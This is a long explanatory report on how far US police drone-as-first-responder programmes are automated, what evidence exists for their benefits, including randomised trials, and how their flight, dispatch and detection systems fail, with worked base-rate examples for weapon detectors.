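# AI in police and surveillance drones: whether and when automated systems should be given operational roles

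## What do police drones already do without a human pilot?

A police drone is a small uncrewed aircraft, usually lighter than 55 pounds (25 kg), that carries a camera and sometimes a heat sensor, loudspeaker or searchlight. Police use drones to look for missing people, photograph crash scenes and keep suspects in view. In the older method, an officer brings the drone in a patrol car, launches it at the scene and flies it by hand. Since 2018, a growing number of American police forces have also run drone as first responder (DFR) programs, in which the drone waits at a fixed site, usually a rooftop dock, and flies to an emergency as soon as the call comes in. It often arrives before the officers. The pilot sits in an office, cannot see the aircraft and relies on instruments, video and automation to fly it. Regulators call this flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

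American police now routinely let software fly their drones, but in most programmes people still decide which calls to send them to, point the camera and interpret the footage. People use the word "autonomous" for several different abilities, which makes it harder to tell how much of the work is automated. Software that flies a drone to a given address is doing a much more modest job than software that chooses the address or picks out a person in the street.

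The police department of Chula Vista, a Californian city of about 277,000, started the first US drone-as-first-responder programme in October 2018. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes the staff its flights needed. An experienced officer indoors, the teleoperator, steered the drone and its camera and talked to officers in patrol cars. A second licensed pilot stood on the roof with a controller, ready to take over if a helicopter came in low, and trained observers watched the sky. Manufacturers have since automated much of the work done on the roof. According to a history in Police1, a trade site for officers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, dropped the requirement for a human observer in 2025.

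### One call from start to finish

St. Louis began its programme on 4 November 2026. That afternoon, a resident of the Penrose neighbourhood called 911 about a man knocking on doors and moving through alleys, and the police sent a drone. *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (STL.News, 2026), which draws on local television reports, describes the response stage by stage.

People decide which calls get a drone, using information that software gathers. The fullest independent description of this stage is *Drone as First Responder*, a practical brief from CJTTEC, a technology testing centre linked to the US Department of Justice. A computer-aided dispatch system lists incoming calls, and some departments add a product called Live911, which lets drone staff hear the caller live. In most programmes, one or more staff members monitor the calls and consider whether the weather allows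 a flight, whether the address is within range, whether department policy covers this type of call, and whether another call needs the drone more. In St. Louis, staff at the Real Time Crime Center, which brings police data feeds together, launched the drone while patrol officers set out as usual.

A gunshot detector, like an emergency call, can trigger a drone response. The detector is a network of microphones that estimates where a suspected shot came from, and it can send the coordinates directly to the drone software.

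Take-off and the flight out need the least human work. David Cameron, who created the drone programme in Campbell, California, says in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* that the box opens, the drone takes off and it follows a pre-programmed route to the call. With a system from the manufacturer BRINC, staff type an address or drop a pin on a map, and weather sensors and cameras on the dock help them judge whether to launch. A person can also take over the piloting through the control software. The St. Louis drone, which can fly at about 35 miles an hour, reached Penrose within minutes.

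Once the drone arrived, people again did most of the work. Operators searched the streets and alleys with the onboard camera and found nobody suspicious. Some departments split this stage between two people. In Miami Beach, a civilian employee flies the drone and studies the scene while a sworn officer radios the information to dispatchers and patrol cars.

Software can stream the video to the phones and car computers of officers on their way, but it does not interpret the video for them. In Penrose, the empty street could have meant that the man had left or that he was standing under a porch. Dispatch staff phoned the caller, who confirmed that the man had gone, so the police cancelled the officers' assignment and freed them for a domestic disturbance elsewhere.

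After a mission, a dock-based drone can fly home, land and recharge without help. Staff check it for damage, either in person or through cameras and sensors. The police in Redmond, Washington, told CJTTEC that they could not quickly swap the batteries of their docked drones, which made their response less efficient. Software stores the video and the flight log, and staff write up the mission in the department's records. Many departments also publish their flight history online.

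A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The St. Louis launch had a human in the loop because the drone stayed on its roof until somebody sent it. A pre-programmed flight to the scene has a human on the loop.

Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, use a finer scale of autonomy. In teleoperation, at one end, a person steers by remote control, perhaps with some help such as automatic collision avoidance. Under "supervisory control", the person gives the robot a destination, monitors its progress and overrides it if necessary. Under "executive control", the person sets only a high-level goal, and the robot works out how to meet it. They add that one robot can sit at different points on the scale for different tasks. A DFR drone does this within a single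 call, so a city council can learn very little from one label for the whole aircraft.

### Six functions under one word

The evidence for automation varies widely across six functions: flying the drone, choosing where to send it, detecting objects, following a person or vehicle, identifying someone, and acting on people. It is therefore more useful to consider each function separately.

Flying is the task that police have really handed over to automated systems. Redmond mainly operates its drones autonomously. Knoxville, Tennessee, plans to cover nearly the whole city with drones from 12 docks. Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville* describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous. Skydio, the American company that makes those docks, advertises a one-click launch, after which the drone flies itself to the scene, and police accounts support this claim.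 The practice is not universal. Miami Beach told CJTTEC that its staff fly most missions by hand because the city is dense and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground. In Brookhaven, Georgia, pilots stationed at the two rooftop sites launch the drones on request.

US rules still require certified pilots even when software flies the drone. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* that these drones have no pilot, though often a person manages the feed. She is right that nobody's hands are on the controls, but her description is misleading about responsibility. When the San Francisco police accidentally exposed live video from five of their drones on the open internet, the stream included the names and email addresses of six police drone pilots,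 DroneXL (2026) reported.

The number of drones per pilot may change. Police1 says waivers now permit one pilot to handle several drones, but Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that as of March 2026 the FAA was still reviewing such requests from public safety agencies case by case. In *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Lawrence (2026) reports the view of Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, that greater reliability and autonomous flight could let departments grow without an extra operator for every drone. This suggests that many departments still need one.

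Vendors' claims about how drones are dispatched differ from police practice. Aerodome, a software company now owned by the surveillance firm Flock Safety, offers a product that can determine whether a 911 call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one automatically. Skydio (2024) advised buyers to look for automatic launches in response to alerts, with a remote operator joining once the drone is on the scene. Police1's history, published in a series that Flock sponsored, goes further and says many agencies are moving to automatic dispatch for selected 911 calls.

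CJTTEC, which is not a vendor, calls automatic dispatch the "next evolution" of drone first responder (DFR) programmes, and two recent programmes fit that description because people still choose which calls get a drone. Gwinnett County, Georgia, connected its drones directly to the dispatch system in October 2026, but a police analyst still decides whether each call meets the launch criteria, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gwinnett County Police debut Drone First Responder program at 2 precincts*. In Cincinnati, operators listen to live 911 calls and pick out the suitable ones. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports that Cincinnati's chief of staff explained this at a session sponsored by Skydio, a drone maker.

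Miami Beach has been testing a feature in which an officer's body camera broadcasts its position and a drone launches and flies there by itself, for instance to watch over a traffic stop. A person has to request the flight, so the feature is very different from software that assesses emergency calls.

New York looks like the most advanced case. Fernández, in *Called 911?*, reports that New York City Police Department (NYPD) drones fly autonomously to selected priority calls, including alerts from the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. The NYPD's policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), likewise refers to "select priority emergency incidents". Neither description establishes that software selects the calls. Automatic dispatch is being sold and tested, but the claim that it is already common relies mainly on vendors' statements.

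Drones already detect obstacles well enough for collision avoidance to be an ordinary feature, and Redmond's police chief singled it out for praise. Detecting a weapon or a threat in the video is much harder, and even Police1's enthusiastic history describes it only as something that artificial intelligence "has the potential" to do. In a 2019 case that King and colleagues recount, a caller in Chula Vista reported a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. The drone's human teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with the supposed gun and told the officers, who then approached without drawing their weapons.

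Software that took over this job would make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alert for something that is not there, such as reporting a gun when the object is a lighter. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. The usefulness of the alerts also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing the system is looking for is among everything it examines.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 people and 10 of them carry a gun, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. It detects 9 of the 10 guns and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else, which produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is about 8 per cent. It also correctly clears 99 per cent of the unarmed people, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

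Police drones already follow people and vehicles in real operations, where officers act on the output, and not only in trials. Lipton says of the San Francisco footage that police do "a lot of locking onto license plates and, particularly, people", and that the drone can navigate itself. Lipton is a critic of these programmes and her evidence is a leak from one city, but the leak records real flights, so it is better evidence about use than a brochure or a policy. It also suggests that the police choose the target and the software keeps the aircraft and camera on it. This removes a practical limit on pursuits, because a pilot no longer has to steer by hand throughout.

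Plate reading on drones is much further along than facial recognition. Flock says its drones can read a licence plate from up to 2,000 feet away, though that range does not show how often the software reads plates correctly. EFF reports that by 2025 the company had quietly turned its drones into "flying ALPRs" (automated licence plate readers) with very little extra software. Some cities have decided against the feature. Knoxville's police, for example, say their drones have neither plate readers nor facial recognition.

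Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as a camera films them. Isaacs and colleagues found it on some police robots, though they do not single out DFR drones. Police can also run recorded drone video through facial recognition later, as The Appeal points out, and the aircraft needs no special equipment for that. An assurance that a drone carries no facial recognition therefore does not rule out its use on the footage. Published policies can also be incomplete. New York's investigations department reviewed the NYPD's drone policy in 2024 and found that it left out several of the drones' capabilities, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Findings from DOI's 2024 report on NYPD's drone program* (2025). The NYPD has since revised the policy.

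Police drones already act on people in mild ways. Redmond uses a loudspeaker and a spotlight, and BRINC sells an attachment that drops medical supplies such as a defibrillator or naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Chula Vista, Brookhaven and Montgomery County, Maryland, all rule out weapons on their drones. After New Orleans residents discovered a draft rule in 2026 that would have allowed weapons, the police withdrew it. Software that decides on its own to use force is still at most a proposal. Drones more often affect people indirectly, by influencing what officers do. In Penrose, the drone helped to call off a patrol car, but a different picture might have brought officers in with their guns drawn.

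### How many police forces do this

Nobody keeps a full count of active drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes, but there are figures for the waivers issued for them. US rules normally require the pilot or an observer to keep a drone in sight, and police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly one out of sight. An FAA representative told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that the agency had granted 976 DFR waivers between the first programme in 2018 and April 2025. That month the FAA simplified the process, and most applications that once took months now take about a week. By February 2026, more than 1,000 agencies held waivers under the faster process, according to records EFF obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

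Adding the two figures to get 2,000 police forces would overstate the total. The newer list includes fire departments and emergency managers, and some agencies probably appear in both counts because the simplified process lets them combine their old waivers into a new one.

Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* reports more than 950 waivers of two legal types combined in the first eight months of the new process. Police1 reports only about 50 waivers from 2018 to early 2024, then more than 1,000 within six months. If 50 and 976 are both right, the FAA must have approved more than 900 waivers in roughly the year before the process changed, unless the sources are counting different kinds of permission. The FAA's 976 deserves more weight because the FAA issues the waivers. Approvals jumped after April 2025 by any of these counts, but how slow they were in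 earlier years remains uncertain.

A waiver permits a drone programme, but the department still has to buy equipment and train staff. Gwinnett County paid $272,000 for its first two drones. In the summer of 2026, New Orleans had its waiver but was still months away from its planned use of drones to respond to 911 calls from the French Quarter. Police in Nashville began a trial without a city council vote or hearing, and ended it in August 2026 after a public outcry.

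There are far fewer running programmes than waivers. King and colleagues counted at least 16 in August 2023, among nearly 18,000 US police agencies. After the rule change of April 2025, CJTTEC put the number at "several dozen" and said that the exact figure was unknown. It has certainly risen since. St. Louis started in November 2026, and FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reported that Tucson started a joint police and fire programme in December. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that a federal rule for routine BVLOS flight was still under review that month. Many more departments own drones of some kind. Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) put the figure at 1,500 by late 2024, while King and colleagues cite a trade association's estimate of more than 3,000.

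Existing programmes are also growing. Cincinnati went from nine docked drones covering about 40 per cent of the city in July 2025 to 25 covering about 90 per cent by March 2026. In San Francisco, monthly flights passed 100 in the spring of 2025 and 600 in February 2026, according to ABC7 News' *A look at SFPD's new drone program*.

Good evidence from other countries is scarce. Isaacs and colleagues mention drone operations against illegal dumping in England, which agencies in Ireland and Japan have since taken up. These operations use drones as mobile cameras for enforcement, and they do not show that Ireland or Japan sends drones to emergency calls. In 2022 the American association DRONERESPONDERS announced a partnership with UAS Norway to promote DFR programmes abroad, but such an agreement, like a waiver, does not show that any drones have been deployed.

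## What do police gain by using automated drones now?

Police mainly gain time, because a drone usually reaches an emergency before a patrol car does. In several programmes, police then find that about one call in five doesn't need a car. Police also say that drones make encounters safer and help them catch suspects. Both claims are plausible, but the controlled results reported so far cover only speed and workload.

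### The case for using drones now

The case for police drones starts with slow response times. The average response time in New Orleans rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023, and in New York from 18 minutes to 33, CJTTEC reports. It attributes the delays largely to the loss of officers. About 180 American forces that answered a survey had a total of 83,497 officers in January 2020 and 79,464 three years later. The Dallas Observer reports that the police chief in Dallas has promoted drones as a way to shorten response times, which lag far behind the city's goals.

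Supporters of early use argue that if a city keeps its drones grounded until somebody proves their worth, some people will come to harm while waiting for a police car. These people are easy to overlook in a debate about the risks of drones because, unlike a person wronged by a faulty system, they can't be identified.

Cardiac arrest is the best example for this argument. Duke Today's *In a U.S. First, Drones Deliver AEDs in North Carolina County* (2025) explains the reasoning behind a project with the Forsyth County sheriff, in which a drone flies a defibrillator to the address while the caller is still on the phone. Between 50 and 70 per cent of patients could survive if someone shocked the heart within two to five minutes, but only about 10 per cent do, largely because most wait for a crew to bring the defibrillator. Bystanders use one in only 1 to 4 per cent of cases. Even here, KFF Health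 News' *Rescue from above* (2024) reported that drones often arrived before first responders in research, but that there was little conclusive evidence of better health.

An ordinary police drone brings only a camera, so any benefit comes from what people do with the picture. WTOP News' *'2026 difference maker'* (2026) describes a call in Fairfax County, Virginia, reporting a man with a bow and arrow beside a road near a shopping mall. The drone got there in 57 seconds and showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing cars, so officers lowered the priority of their response. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes a similar call about an angry man waving a gun. The pilot saw a phone in the man's right hand and nothing in his left, and the officers on their way turned off their sirens.

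Some support for this comes from outside the police. Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer who challenges police technology in court, told Fernández that a drone offers "information before anyone commits", which a patrol car cannot provide. He added that a drone cannot make an arrest or treat a patient. Officers seem to want the information. A Chula Vista sergeant told Government Technology that his colleagues used to joke about the drones and now complain when the drones are not flying.

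A short-staffed force may gain more from using drones on calls that turn out not to need an officer than on dramatic ones. Cincinnati's police department was about 140 officers below its authorised strength when it began to look at drones. Its operators now use them to check whether the cars in a reported collision have already left, or whether somebody has cleared an obstruction from the road. At a vendor-sponsored session covered by Police1, the department's chief of staff said that officers could stand down from 21 per cent of calls, which she called the biggest benefit.

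Police also use drones to search for missing people. Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results* credits two drones with helping to find a five-year-old boy in under five minutes. In St. Louis, drone pilots joined the search for another missing boy within hours of the programme's approval, but an officer on the ground found him. The police there said only that the drones checked some of the boy's usual places and left officers free to search elsewhere.

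### The forces' own figures

Fort Worth, Texas, ran a two-month pilot with drones from Flock Safety. According to city results reported in Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities*, the drone went to 162 emergency calls and took 112 seconds on average to arrive. It arrived first at 76 calls (47 per cent) and let the police clear 11 (7 per cent) without sending officers. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *'Eyes in the sky'* reports that eight officers and two sergeants run the programme, which has two active drones. If the pilot needed anything like that team, the 11 saved journeys cannot have saved as much staff time as it used. The city's case then depends on how useful the pictures were to officers who did attend, which none of these figures measures.

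Chula Vista has the longest record. Its police have flown more than 25,000 missions since 2018 and say that a drone arrives in about 97 seconds on average and resolves roughly one call in five without a patrol unit. The Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reported an arrival time of 148 seconds across about 2,500 calls, of which 589 (24 per cent) needed no patrol car. The drones now arrive faster, while the share of calls resolved without a patrol car has stayed roughly level as the programme has grown. It handled about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, when it covered 5 per cent of all calls to the department.

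London's figures so far cover only activity. The Metropolitan Police has nine drones at three sites, which go to around 200 incidents a week, or about three a day for each drone, according to LBC's *Met Police to announce facial recognition rollout alongside drone coverage across London*. Its head, Sir Mark Rowley, wants drones in every borough within a year. He says they get "visuals from the scene in minutes", but LBC doesn't give an average arrival time or the number of journeys saved. Police have piloted the same model elsewhere in Britain, including in Norfolk, where the nearest police helicopters are far away, but LBC reports no results from there either.

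Other American programmes publish figures similar to Fort Worth's and Chula Vista's. Reyes reports the Orlando police chief's figures in *'Keep our community safe'*, and Skydio advertises figures from Lakewood, Colorado.

| Programme | Calls or flights | Average arrival | Drone arrived first | Cleared without officers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth, two-month pilot | 162 | 112 seconds | 47% | 7% | Tom's Hardware |
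| Chula Vista, since 2018 | over 25,000 | 97 seconds | not given | about 20% | Fernández |
| Fairfax County, first missions | 100 | 83 seconds | 71% | not given | WTOP News |
| Brookhaven, 2024 | over 1,700 | 70 seconds | 72% | not given | CJTTEC |
| Orlando, test period | over 900 | not given | 43% | not given | Reyes |
| Lakewood, first 11 weeks | 590 | not given | 77% | 38% | Skydio |

All these figures come from police forces or from companies that sell them drones, and they are hard to compare. For example, Lakewood's 38 per cent may be a share of only the calls where the drone arrived first. If so, the figure for all its flights is about 29 per cent.

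Reported drone arrival times depend on when timing starts. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the police dashboard showed drones arriving in just over a minute on average, according to WTOP News' *Drones by the numbers* (2024). Researchers later timed the county's drones from the emergency call, which includes the caller's whole wait, and found a median of 4.6 minutes. The dashboard probably starts timing at launch, though the two figures also come from different periods.

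Comparisons with patrol cars can mislead too. The Marshall Project (2023) compared Chula Vista's average drone response time of under two minutes with officers' averages of more than 20 minutes in 14 of 15 other departments. Those departments police different cities, and their officers have to answer every sort of call, while a drone pilot can skip calls that are indoors or out of range. In Dallas, pilots send drones to nearly every vehicle collision within two miles of a dock and choose the other calls by experience and intuition. This selection also affects how many journeys drones save officers, because a pilot who is good at spotting calls that will come to nothing can clear more of them than the same drone would if it went to calls at random.

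A police force can also compare its own results before and after it starts using drones. Arlington, Texas, says its response time for the most urgent calls fell from just over twelve minutes to seven during its pilot (DroneXL, 2026). That is a large improvement, but anything else that changed in the same months could have contributed. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In Orlando, homicides fell by 58 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but the police only began testing their drones in October. If they had started the previous winter, the drones would have appeared to cause the fall.

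### What the randomised trials found

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who spent 20 years as a police officer, led what he believes is the first randomised trial of drones as first responders. Neither police forces nor drone makers pay him, according to South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026). He worked with two departments, which Fernández identifies as Montgomery County and Philadelphia. One department sent drones to randomly selected calls, and the other made drones available on randomly selected days. Randomising stops pilots from favouring calls that make drones look good.

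The two designs also complement each other. If drones free officers for other work, calls without a drone benefit too, so comparing calls on the same day misses part of the gain that comparing whole days captures.

The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* covers 652 drone flights in Montgomery County from December 2025 to April 2026. The drones' median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol cars, and almost half arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. When both a drone and a car went, the drone arrived first nearly 74 per cent of the time. Pilots decided that 19.5 per cent of the deployments needed no officer, which is close to what Chula Vista and Cincinnati claim and well below Lakewood's figure.

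Response times also improved on calls that no drone attended. Mourtgos takes this as a sign that the drones relieved patrol officers of some work, so they could reach other people sooner. For a short-staffed force this may be the most important result, because people get an officer earlier, which sending a drone does not guarantee.

Response times improved by less than the gap between 4.6 and 12.3 minutes suggests. Drones helped most with Priority 2 calls, such as shoplifting or vandalism in progress, where Fernández estimates that response times improved by roughly two minutes. The researchers cautioned that they could not tell from their data whether faster arrival was worth the money, the organisational effort and the loss of privacy.

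The Montgomery County drones were also less automated than the self-launching docks vendors now sell. Pilots listened to live 911 calls and decided when to launch, and the county's protocols required a pilot on the roof to keep the aircraft in sight. The trial is therefore good evidence for drones operated by trained people, but it leaves open whether a self-launching dock would do as well with fewer staff. Mourtgos has joined an application for federal money to study that question.

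San Francisco's police have designed a drone trial limited to low-priority calls. In one district, the pilot will flip a coin for each eligible call to decide whether to send a drone, while a second district serves as a comparison (Coles, 2026, *Trial Phoenix*). The main outcomes are how long callers wait, how long calls take to clear and how they end. Officer safety is a secondary outcome, but the police will estimate it from past injuries on the types of call that drones take over, rather than by comparing injuries with and without drones. The registry entry contains no results. Calgary began a 90-day trial in September 2026 that will also look at public and officer safety, according to the Calgary Police Service (2026).

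### Does an earlier arrival change how calls end?

Faster arrival matters to the public only if it affects outcomes such as whether anyone gets hurt or whether the police catch the right person. Advocates believe it does. One article in Police1 argues that faster responses make arrests more likely, so a drone that arrives within 90 seconds should lead to more of them. A drone may well help by tracking which way a suspect runs, but it can't arrest anyone, so research on faster officers doesn't show how much it would help.

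Police forces count the arrests that drones assist. Chula Vista's police said drones assisted in 322 arrests over their first 2,500 or so calls, and Skydio links 59 arrests in 11 weeks to Lakewood's single drone. Orlando's chief credits his drones with helping to find more than 150 suspects and says they provided useful information in 92 per cent of cases. Nobody knows how many of those suspects officers would have found anyway, and departments tend to be generous when they rate the usefulness of their own information.

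The evidence that drones reduce the use of force is mostly stories like the one about the stick. These stories are believable, because an officer who expects a stick is less likely to arrive with a gun drawn. But the officers in Fairfax might have recognised the stick when they got there, even without a drone. Mourtgos says only that drones may reduce the use of force, and he left that question to his second study, in a large urban department. The public accounts of his results give no figures for force, injuries or arrests. It is reasonable for a council buying drones today to think they might prevent police shootings, but there is little evidence yet that they do.

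In an independent review for Berkeley's Police Accountability Board in February 2026, the UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center compared San Francisco's clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police close) before and after the city's drone programme began. It compared a high-drone group of crimes (robbery, assault and burglary) with a group that involved few drones or none (rape, arson and larceny, or ordinary theft). Clearance in the high-drone group rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the year before the drones and 3.9 points in the year after, so the gain grew by 0.6 points. In the low-drone group, the gain grew by 5.9 points. The centre concluded that the high-drone crimes had underperformed.

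That conclusion depends on arson, for which clearance jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 per cent. Without arson, the improvement in the low-drone group slowed by 0.9 points, so the high-drone group did better. The grouping is also doubtful. The centre reports that 78 per cent of San Francisco's drone missions concerned property crime. Larceny is a property crime but was put in the low-drone group, so that group may have involved many drone missions. The centre acknowledges the swing in arson and calls its comparison descriptive rather than causal. San Francisco's figures do not establish whether drones help to solve crimes.

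The centre advised Berkeley to reject its police department's drone proposal, partly because it found no support for the promised savings in staff time. That was a fair reading in February, but the randomised trial has since provided some evidence of savings. The centre also found no support for the claims about safety and de-escalation, and that criticism is still fair.

### Which calls the drones answer

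The argument from delay is strongest when someone's survival depends on minutes, but most drone flights probably don't involve such emergencies. In Chula Vista's early figures, 37 per cent of flights went to a person causing a disturbance and another 16 per cent to psychological evaluations. Collisions are among the most common calls in Dallas. San Francisco's drones fly mostly to property crimes and have also flown over public events such as Pride.

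Police can reply that minor calls sometimes turn dangerous. The Chula Vista paper, which is about calls involving mental illness, puts "routine" in quotation marks when it describes the calls that drones have changed. A disturbance or a psychological evaluation can indeed end in violence, and a dispatcher cannot know which one will. Yet in the cases that police describe to reporters, the call nearly always turns out to be less serious than it sounded. A reported gun was a phone, a reported bow was a stick, and in Orlando a possible stabbing led to an arrest for a punch. Such cases are a good reason to send a drone when a caller reports a weapon, but a much weaker reason to send one to a car with a dented bumper.

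Drones are justified for minor calls if the patrol journeys they save are worth more than the flights cost. The Berkeley centre says that Chula Vista first tried to absorb the salaries of its drone staff, but the city council then had to approve $1.5 million a year. Spread over the 4,600 calls of 2023, that would be about $330 a flight, or roughly $1,600 for each call that needed no patrol car. These figures are rough because the budget and the call count may be from different years, and flights that save no journey also have some value. Still, $1,600 is a lot to spend to avoid sending a patrol car to a minor call. Cincinnati moved officers off patrol to fly its drones, so their hours should be subtracted from the hours the drones save.

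The Berkeley centre made a similar distinction in its fallback advice. If the council wanted drones anyway, it should try them for 12 months on violent crime, fires and search and rescue, but not property crime.

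## How do automated drones go wrong, and how often?

An automated drone can lose its way, respond to the wrong call, misinterpret what its camera films or match a face to the wrong name. How often this happens depends on the job as much as on the software. A gun detector's alerts may be correct 99 per cent of the time when it checks reported gunmen, but only 8 per cent of the time when it scans a crowd. An error rate therefore means little without a description of where and on whom it was measured.

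### Failures in flight

A drone flying out of its pilot's sight depends on a radio link, an estimate of its own position and sensors that detect obstacles. If the link drops, the pilot loses the video and cannot take over, and the drone falls back on programmed behaviour such as hovering or flying home. Tall buildings can block or reflect the satellite signals the drone uses to estimate its position. Darkness and smoke make obstacles harder to detect, and thin wires are hard to detect even on a clear day.

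Alessandro Saviolo, an engineer whose doctorate was on flying drones without GPS, argues in HSToday's *Four Reasons Why Autonomous Drone Demos Can Mislead Public Safety Buyers* that the most serious failures are often gradual. The position estimate drifts and the drone begins to hesitate near obstacles, but the video still looks normal, so the operator feels in control and intervenes too late. Buyers rarely see this, he says, because demonstrations are short and held in good light with a clear radio signal. His article is an opinion piece and gives no failure counts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for DFR programmes because their pilots know the drone's condition only from a screen.

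A collision with a helicopter or light aircraft could do the most harm. Programmes that no longer post an observer on the roof rely on right-of-way rules and equipment that detects other aircraft. Aircraft that don't broadcast their position are the hardest to avoid.

To work out a crash rate, a city needs the number of crashes and the number of hours flown. The programme results in the previous section cover flights, arrival times and saved patrol journeys, so a crash rate can't be calculated from them. Even a record with no crashes would leave the true rate uncertain. As a rule of thumb, if a drone has flown *n* times without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 in *n*. If all 162 of Fort Worth's trial flights had gone perfectly, the drone might still crash once in every 54 flights. A perfect record over Chula Vista's 25,000 missions would lower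 that limit to about one in 8,000. But Chula Vista's early flights had a pilot on the roof, so that record wouldn't show how often drones crash when a dock launches them by itself.

### Failures in dispatch

Bad information can send a drone to the wrong place or to a harmless scene. Callers mistake phones and sticks for weapons, as they did in Dallas and Fairfax County. A gunshot detector might mistake a firework for a shot, and software that listens to calls could mishear an address.

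A false positive at this stage usually results in a wasted flight and some footage of people who have done nothing wrong, though the flight is useful if it corrects the caller's mistake. A false negative is worse because when the software wrongly rates a call as minor, no drone flies and there is no video to reveal the mistake. To find these errors, a department would have to review a sample of the calls that the software rejected, since its list of completed flights leaves them out.

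### Failures in perception

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers on detecting and recognising people from the air. People look small from a drone, and from directly overhead little more than their head and shoulders is visible. The camera's movement blurs the picture, and rain, fog, shadow and trees hide parts of it. One widely used person detector scored 50 per cent lower on drone images than on ground images, and another scored 30 per cent lower. Both are older models, so the drop may be smaller with newer software.

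Weapons are even harder to detect than people because they are much smaller. In one aerial dataset described in the survey, most people measure 32 pixels or less. If a standing adult is 30 pixels tall, a 20-centimetre handgun is three or four pixels long. A zoom lens can enlarge it, but the camera then covers less of the scene.

Heat cameras help find people in the dark. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method that combines thermal images from several viewpoints to find partly hidden people, with 96 per cent precision and a 93 per cent detection rate. This is valuable in a search for a missing child. But a heat image shows much less of a person's face or what they are holding than an ordinary image does, so success at finding people in the dark doesn't mean a system can judge whether they are dangerous.

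Following a person becomes difficult when they disappear under a bridge or into a crowd, because the software must determine whether the person who comes out is the same one. Researchers test a similar skill, called re-identification, by having software match people across different cameras. One method scored 94.2 and 89.1 per cent on two sets of ground images but 63.4 per cent on a set of aerial ones. Tracking is easier while the drone keeps the person in view, but if it picks up the wrong person after a gap, it will direct officers to a stranger.

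### Why a test score does not carry over to the street

In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) trained a detector for guns, knives and blunt weapons, then tested it on 2,191 new images. It found 90.2 per cent of the weapons (its recall), and 94.3 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision). These are good scores, but only 444 of the test images showed no weapon, whereas almost every image from a street shows none.

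Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it depends on how many of the images show weapons. If each of the other 1,747 images showed one weapon, the detector found about 1,576 weapons and made about 95 false detections. If it examined 100,000 street images containing 10 weapons and made false detections at the same rate per image, it would find 9 of the weapons and make about 4,300 false detections.

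That estimate is probably too harsh. The weaponless images showed phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, which look more like weapons than an empty pavement does. The finished system also raises an alarm only after it detects a weapon in several video frames. But the images came from general public collections, so the test did not measure how well the detector works from a drone's height and angle.

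The same researchers did test another part of their system, which recognises fights and vandalism, on unfamiliar footage. It was 94.3 per cent accurate on clips held back from its training material, but 86.7 per cent accurate on 150 clips from a separate collection of real surveillance video, where it missed 18 per cent of the fights and 22 per cent of the vandalism. Dumitru and Spînu say it mainly missed incidents that were very short or filmed from a distance, and drones usually film from a distance.

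### The base-rate calculation

In the first section's invented example, the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unarmed people, and about 8 per cent of its alerts were right. A better detector might wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of unarmed people and still find 90 per cent of the guns. If a drone used it to film a crowd of 100,000 in which 10 people carried a visible gun, it would produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Its precision would still be about 8 per cent, because guns are ten times rarer in this crowd than in the first example, which cancels out the improvement in the detector.

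A second check can make alerts much more reliable. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the correct alerts and only 5 per cent of the false ones. About 8 correct alerts and 5 false ones remain, so 62 per cent are correct. However, the system now misses nearly 2 of the 10 guns instead of 1.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If half the false alerts come from objects that fool both checks, such as a realistic toy gun, about 53 false alerts remain and precision is only 13 per cent.

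| Invented case | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Guns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people, 10 armed, one check | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Same crowd, with an independent second check | 8.1 | 5 | 62% | 1.9 |
| Same crowd, but half the false alerts fool both checks | 8.1 | 52.5 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 reported gunmen, 100 armed, one check | 90 | 0.9 | 99% | 10 |
| Same reports, but 5% of unarmed people look armed to the software | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |

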